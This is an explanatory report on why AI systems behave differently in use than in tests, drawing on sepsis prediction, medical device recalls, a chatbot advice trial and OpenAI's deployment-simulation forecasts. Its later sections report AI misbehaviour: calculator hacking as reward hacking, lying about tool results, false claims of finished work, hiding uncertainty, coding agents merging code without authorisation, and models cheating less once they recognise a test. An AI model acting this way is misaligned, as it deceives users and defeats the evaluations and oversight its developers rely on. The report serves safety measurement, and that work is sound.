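Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that it did about as well as Epic had reported, and better than version 1 at every site. All four health systems had first trained it further on their own patients, which probably reduced the shift. This time, Epic had also trained the model on the same clinical definition that Wong and colleagues used to judge it, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

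Even version 2 raises many false alarms. With its threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis, depending on the site. This partly reflects how rare sepsis is. If s is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, f the share of other patients that it flags, and p the share of patients with sepsis, the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is

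s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)].

At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and 12% of the patients without sepsis, so a flagged patient had about a 26% chance of having sepsis. If the same model served a hospital where only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, that chance would be about 8%, even if the model flagged the same share of each group. Doctors would have to examine about 12 flagged patients to find one case, instead of four.

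A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Google faced a similar problem when it ran a breast-screening system at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how researchers monitored the share of women the system would have called back and adjusted its threshold to local conditions.

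People's responses to a model can also distort measurements of how well it works. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to order both, making the case more likely to count as sepsis and the alert as correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't rise after the hospitals installed version 2, so the distortion was probably small.

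### Recalls of AI medical devices

Researchers have studied the retinopathy and sepsis systems unusually closely in use. For most AI medical devices, the closest thing to a public count of failures is the US record of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched these records to every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by November 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of these 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement.

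About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The health-care reporter Anuja Vaidya notes that this is roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which lets a company show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one without first testing it on patients. The researchers suggest that the process may overlook early failures of AI devices, but the share of early recalls is high partly because many AI devices are new and haven't had time for a late recall.

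*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that devices without information on clinical performance were more likely to be recalled. Few devices had left the market altogether. Recalls are a poor substitute for a failure rate because they don't show how often a device was wrong, and a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that there is very little evidence on whether these products make patients healthier.

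### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The screening systems take a photograph or a patient's records and return a result. A chatbot depends much more on its user, who decides what to tell it and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested how much difference this makes, with 1,298 adults in the UK.

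Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then read up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups had to consult a language model, a different one for each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

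The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told the participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best response, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

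Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants who used a model succeeded, those odds imply a success rate of about 47% for the control group. Participants who used a model chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The failure rate for naming a condition was therefore about 5% for the models alone and at least 65% for people using them, or about 13 times as high. The scoring may exaggerate this gap somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Answers that named more conditions had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem because both groups were people answering the same questions.

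Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details, though in seven of these the user supplied more later. These incomplete messages are a form of distribution shift, because the models had received complete descriptions when tested without users. The models sometimes handled the new inputs badly. Two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

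The second loss came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but at most half as many final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

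Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well in different scenarios from real people, so a developer couldn't even have used them to find which scenarios real users would struggle with.

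The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to read carefully, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them would do any better. A model that asked more questions and offered fewer wrong suggestions could well narrow the gap.

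### Conversations over several turns

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this affects a model's work. The researchers split each of 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and elementary maths, into short messages. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn. In one maths problem, a boy needs 60 snowballs, and only the last of five messages mentions that some melt.

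Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it when new information arrived. For the two models tested in more detail, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause problems.

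The researchers ran every task ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, and the gap between its best and worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a model could often still do the task, but a user couldn't rely on it to do so. A tester who runs each task once and reports the average would miss this.

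Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when it received them in pieces. Restating everything at each turn raised the score for instructions in pieces to 65.3%, and a single summary at the end raised it to 76.6%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models haven't lost any ability, but misinterpret what users mean. Their method for correcting these misinterpretations considerably reduced the drop in performance.

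Laban and Hayashi think the losses are larger with real people, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. The Oxford results give this some support. But the losses could also be smaller, because real users often give most of the details at the start, and all 15 models are now well behind the best available.

These experiments measured success at tasks, not safety. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Even safeguards that don't weaken are more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation than in a short one, because small risks add up over many replies, as they do over an agent's many steps. To tell whether safeguards are also weakening, a developer has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversations. OpenAI's tests of Astra included long simulated conversations about self-harm,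 which can expose such weakening, although the Oxford trial is a reason for some caution about simulated users.

### When the answer is right and the user gets it wrong

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant how to fix a bookcase to a plasterboard wall. The assistant explains where to drill and then adds, correctly, that the screws in the box won't hold in plasterboard. The customer stops reading before the warning and uses those screws, and the bookcase falls over. People could disagree about whether the system has behaved worse than it did in tests.

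If the misbehaviour rate counts replies with wrong advice, the accident doesn't raise it, because the reply was correct. A test of the assistant's replies would still accurately estimate how often they are wrong. Training the model to know more about walls wouldn't prevent another accident like this one.

But the shop provides the assistant to help customers put up furniture safely, and the assistant's output includes the order of its sentences as well as the facts in them. If putting the warning first would have prevented most such accidents, the system has a fault that the shop can fix. The Thai clinics' experience supports this broader view, since Google reduced unnecessary journeys by changing what happened to rejected images.

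A control group helps to set a reasonable limit on which misunderstandings count as the system's fault, since somebody can always imagine a clearer reply. If customers make more mistakes with the assistant than with the printed instructions, something about the assistant is causing the extra mistakes, even if every sentence it writes is true. If they make fewer, the remaining mistakes are still worth reducing, but they aren't evidence that the assistant does harm.

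Cases as clear as the bookcase may also be less common than the Oxford results seem to suggest. In about a third of those conversations, the model never named a relevant condition, so the user had no correct answer to misunderstand. When it did name one, it often named wrong ones too, and a person without medical training had to choose between them. It would be unfair to blame users for all of these failures. The shop can count wrong advice separately from bookcases that customers put up wrongly after correct advice.

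## Measured differences between test results and use in chatbots and agents

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update included no sycophancy rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often three later models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with counts from real use. Their method, *deployment simulation*, gives a new model the messages people have already sent to an old one.

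### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, another AI model that labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
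5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The furniture shop could do the same with last month's chats before switching its assistant to a new model. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but the estimates didn't noticeably improve.

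The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. They left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. The results therefore describe ordinary use of ChatGPT, not products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

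The grader checked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts, misreporting what a tool returned or claiming that unfinished work is done.

### Why failure rates on hard prompts need converting

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One was that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The other was based on OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards and uses them in release decisions.

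Failure rates on such prompts are very different from the rates in use. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the prompts on harassment, but only 0.063% of its replies in use contained harassment, a use-to-test ratio of 0.003. The test rates also poorly predict which problems are more common in use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts on graphic violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content, but in use, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence.

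To turn these results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of hard prompts that a model fails and q is its misbehaviour rate in use. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent crime, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4. The simulation had predicted 12.0.

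### How good the forecasts were

From one model to the next, the rate for a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%), hardly better than chance. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the hard prompts 16 times.

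The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Use ÷ forecast |
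|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

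Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was almost exactly right. A developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase.

Of the 20 categories, 12 were more common in use than forecast, seven were less common and one matched the forecast. Together, the eleven kinds of disallowed content were about 1.4 times as common in use as forecast, a far smaller ratio than the eightfold average for the older avionics tests.

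Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast with

loss = −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and k the rate in use. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. It lost the most ground on made-up facts, followed by calculator hacking. Without made-up facts, its average loss would have been the lower of the two.

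The simulation came closer to the rate after release than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way makes the simulation look better in the first group, because using the previous model's rate amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to be nearly right only where rates changed little. The grouping also isn't possible before release, when nobody knows which categories will change.

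The researchers registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They had registered an earlier set on March 6, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their inputs. One made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. After they corrected both, the simulation still had a lower average loss than the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the team no longer counts this as a confirmed prediction.

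### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched for information. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer wanted.

Nobody was tracking calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, so it is a good test of the audit in step 3. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release afterwards, the audit found the behaviour in the simulated replies, although the old conversations didn't contain it. It was probably fairly easy to find, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. This one success is therefore weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer behaviours.

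For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop to about a sixth of that rate, when in fact it roughly tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(5.4) be the rate in use, r(5.4→5.2) the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2, and r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it replays its own conversations. Then

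r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first bracket compares the same model on the same traffic, so it should equal 1 if the simulation is faithful. The second bracket measures the effect of the changed traffic. If one bracket is above 1 and the other is below, the errors partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from ChatGPT. If it had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the simulation must account for at least a factor of eight (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this. Tools are harder to simulate because a web search may return different pages a month later.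 Calculator hacking happens through the browser, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

Changes in traffic probably mattered less because GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model after only a few months, and most people presumably went on asking for the same things. A major new feature could change what they ask for. Traffic also varies from week to week. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also edited system prompts during those periods. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

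In the use-to-test ratio, the first bracket is test error and the second is a change in the conditions of use. So the biggest gaps between forecast and actual results in ChatGPT came mostly from faults in the test, and better engineering could remove many of them.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and each result depends on files and servers that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems isn't safe either, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

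Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model

- the record of the original session, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
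- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it which was real. Without the extra information, the simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, so a person or a stronger model might still notice differences.

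The simulation's misbehaviour rates also need to match those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the margin of error. The team then used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave when used by OpenAI's staff, and predicted that it would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour, so the evidence for agents is weaker than for chat.

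### Using public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with *WildChat*, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

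Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but would still mislead an auditor in more than a third of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at which behaviours WildChat can forecast. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on these old conversations as in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages. But the forecasts were much worse for six categories of agent behaviour, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages,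 and 3% consist of a single greeting, so the sample contains few of the long tasks in which such failures arise.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the Williams study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the honesty categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for hidden uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. A grader that sees only the confident answer can't easily tell that the model is hiding doubts.

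Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models had also been assessed with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of these models nearly matched. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because everyday faults, such as making things up, drive the scores in both. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

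### Failures too rare for the simulation

According to OpenAI, the method as tested is limited to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had held one conversation a week, that failure would have occurred about 50 times a week.

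Even above this limit, the forecasts rest on few cases. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, so 200,000 replies would contain two or three examples. The audit can also miss rare misbehaviour. It found no new kind in 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, provided that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

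Simulating more conversations would lower these limits, as would deliberately sampling riskier ones and correcting for the bias. Neither helps if a new model can do something that nobody could ask of the old one. For rare but severe harms, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, which look for failures without estimating how common they are.

### How easily models recognise tests

Another advantage of old conversations is that they don't look like tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the research, argues that a model's ability to recognize tests undermines the conclusions drawn from them unless developers address it. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

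Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests. The groups included public and private tests of both ability and safety, with exam questions and coding tasks among them. It wrongly classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it was no more likely to label them as tests than real ones.

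These percentages only measure what the model can work out when asked. To find out what it was thinking about during the task, the researchers used a monitor to read GPT-5.2's reasoning. In alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or pursues aims its developer didn't intend, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018% of cases. In simulated use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. A model can therefore be very good at recognising tests when asked, but mention being tested in only a minority of them.

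Recognising a test affects a model's results only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert misbehaviour and adding awareness led to less. These results support the common concern that models behave better when they recognise a test.

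Newer models differ in how much they react to signs of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving two of Anthropic's models a task on which they tended to cheat. When an extra line told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating rate by a factor of about five.

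In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined the model's internal state and a judge model scored the findings. Recognising a test appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

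### Agents that did worse in safety tests than in use

OpenAI has since directly compared agents' behaviour in tests and in use, but found that they behaved worse in the tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They matched test situations with decisions in real use that called for a similar judgement. All six models had lower success rates in the tests, some substantially lower.

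The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their success rate. Telling them the evaluation's aim changed it substantially, and correct and incorrect aims moved it in opposite directions.

If the furniture shop tests its agent with a pile of returns, one of which is over the refund limit, the agent may think the test measures how many returns it can finish, and approve that refund too. With a real customer it has no test to interpret, so it may stop and ask a manager. The shop would then conclude from the test that its agent is less careful than it is with customers.

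Academic work on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this account. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases in which the model reasoned that someone was testing its abilities from cases in which it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its abilities were being tested. Averaging the two kinds of cases would hide this difference and could suggest that awareness of a test has little effect.

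The experiment with stated aims shows that what agents think a test is for affects their results, but it doesn't show that this explains the whole gap. Testers may also choose harder warnings and obstacles than agents usually meet in use, even when both situations call for a similar decision. Developers shouldn't simply state the correct aim in every test, because an agent that knows a shop is checking whether it respects the refund limit will probably respect it, and the shop will learn little about how the agent behaves in normal use.

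### What the two OpenAI studies imply together

The two studies suggest that a safety test predicts behaviour best when it gives the model a real task in realistic surroundings. Hiding that it is a test isn't enough. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* makes a similar point with the example of a model that believes a cybersecurity test is real, but later behaves differently because its actual job isn't like the test. Williams and colleagues' simulation of GPT-5.4 had the same weakness. The conversations looked real to the model, yet the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

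Neither study supports applying a single correction to every test. Misbehaviour in ChatGPT was somewhat more common than forecast from the simulation, but far less common than failures on hard prompts. The agents behaved better in use than in their safety tests, which is evidence against a general rule that systems behave worse after release.

Tests of agents can also miss failures. OpenAI has described building new tests for a model that works on very long tasks, based on failures it had seen in actual use. Its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. Passing its existing tests would not have ruled out such failures.

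Both studies come from OpenAI, which chose the models, the traffic and the definitions of misbehaviour. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it can forecast how its models behave and that they behave better with real users than in tests. Williams and colleagues published their worst error and the corrections that weakened their results, so they are less likely to have deliberately made the results look good. But outsiders cannot rerun the comparison, because the conversations are private.

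*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study for the research group Transluce, used AI judges to examine about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In a public collection, agents seriously evaded review in 1.9% of sessions, for example by merging code without authorisation, and seriously oversold their work in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap may have several causes, but it shows how much the rates depend on whose sessions are measured. Without matching rates from pre-release tests, these figures can't show how behaviour in use compares with behaviour in tests.

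OpenAI uses deployment simulation alongside its other tests. *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. It lists deployment simulation under monitoring, and discusses test recognition together with whether results from the fixed tests carry over to real use.

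In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 13, 2026), the outside group Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

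## Whether behaviour in use should be expected to be worse

The argument for expecting worse behaviour after release has four premises. The evidence supports the first three, which are that a test result holds for one configuration and one set of conditions, that both usually change, and that the changes can greatly affect behaviour. The evidence is mixed on the fourth, that the changes tend to make behaviour worse. Fine-tuning on general instructions usually weakened refusals, but OpenAI's agents did better in real use than in the company's safety tests. In principle a change could improve behaviour as easily as worsen it, so the fourth premise needs a reason why harm is more likely.

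### Scores that are partly luck

One reason to expect worse behaviour in use is that developers adjust a system until it passes. A system can pass because it is good or because the test happened to go well, so the systems that pass have, on average, had better luck in the test than other systems.

Let V be a system's true quality, X the luck of the test, and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a system scores 2, V and X must add up to 2. They have the same distribution, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and the expected value of each is half the total:

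E[V | U = 2] = 1.

In new tests of the same kind, this system would score 1 on average. Its first score probably made it look better than it was, so the new score wouldn't mean that it had got worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of quality, gives a more general formula. If both means are 0, it becomes

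E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

A test four times as long would cut the variance of the luck to 0.25. A system that scored 2 would then have an expected true quality of 1.6.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. This can happen even when the developer doesn't compare several systems. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) argues that when people choose an uncertain option because its estimate passes a positive threshold, they overvalue it. For example, with a pass mark of 2, the systems that pass have an average score of 2.6 but an average true quality of 1.3.

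The effect can be large when failures are rare. Suppose the furniture shop tries ten versions of its system prompt, all of which lead to wrong refunds in 2% of conversations, and tests each on 500 conversations. A typical version will fail about ten times, but the luckiest will fail only five or six times. If the shop picks that version and expects a failure rate of 1.1%, the actual rate of 2% will be nearly twice as high.

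Published scores seem to contain less luck than this. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on 14 public benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again. It estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The leaders' true failure rate would then be 21.7% instead of 20.8%, or 1.04 times as high. That difference is large enough to change the ranking, since seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points, but too small to separate a safe system from a dangerous one.

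Luck can build up if a developer reuses the same test questions for one decision after another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automated searches for better prompts and found that the winning prompt's score on the questions used in the search can overstate how well it will do on new ones, sometimes by enough to change which system looks best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out what happens when a system keeps every change that measures as an improvement. Suppose a change lowers quality by e, and the test's error has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the test overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement about half as large as the harm.

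Selection explains why a score may be too good, but not why a system would get worse after release. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the estimate of how well the choice will turn out is bad, not the choice itself. In the use-to-test ratio, this overestimate is test error, and it would appear even if the configuration and conditions stayed the same. A developer can remove most of it by testing the chosen system again on questions that weren't used to choose it, an approach that *Goodhart Taxonomy* compares to setting aside data for a final test.

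The simple derivation may also understate the problem, because it assumes that very large errors are rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* discusses a proof that the result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. For example, a model that has found a way to fool the grader may get a perfect score whatever its quality, and a developer who picks the top scorer will then pick that model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection can become useless or even harmful in such cases. However, the proof assumes that errors are independent of quality, which a reviewer quoted in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds implausible.

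### Moving away from the tested settings

Developers also tune a system for the conditions in their tests. If they have found the settings with the lowest possible misbehaviour rate, any later change can only raise it. Close to the minimum, the rate is roughly

r = r₀ + k × d²,

where r₀ is the lowest rate, d is the size of the change and k measures how sensitive the system is. Suppose r₀ is 0.10% and a change of size 1 raises the rate to 0.11%. A change five times as large raises it to 0.35%. Small changes therefore do little damage. This fits the results for compression, where storing weights in 4 bits made little difference and 3 bits did much more harm.

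The argument fails if the system's original settings didn't already minimise harmful outcomes. Adding an approval policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes, so its earlier settings can't have been the best available. The best settings for a developer's tests may also differ from the best ones for a furniture shop, so a shop that edits its prompt with its own customers in mind may reduce harmful outcomes.

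The argument is more convincing for behaviour that developers have already made very rare, because a change made without safety in mind can then increase the behaviour much more than it can reduce it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. No change could have lowered that rate by more than 0.7 percentage points, but some raised it by more than 50 points.

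### Attackers who keep trying

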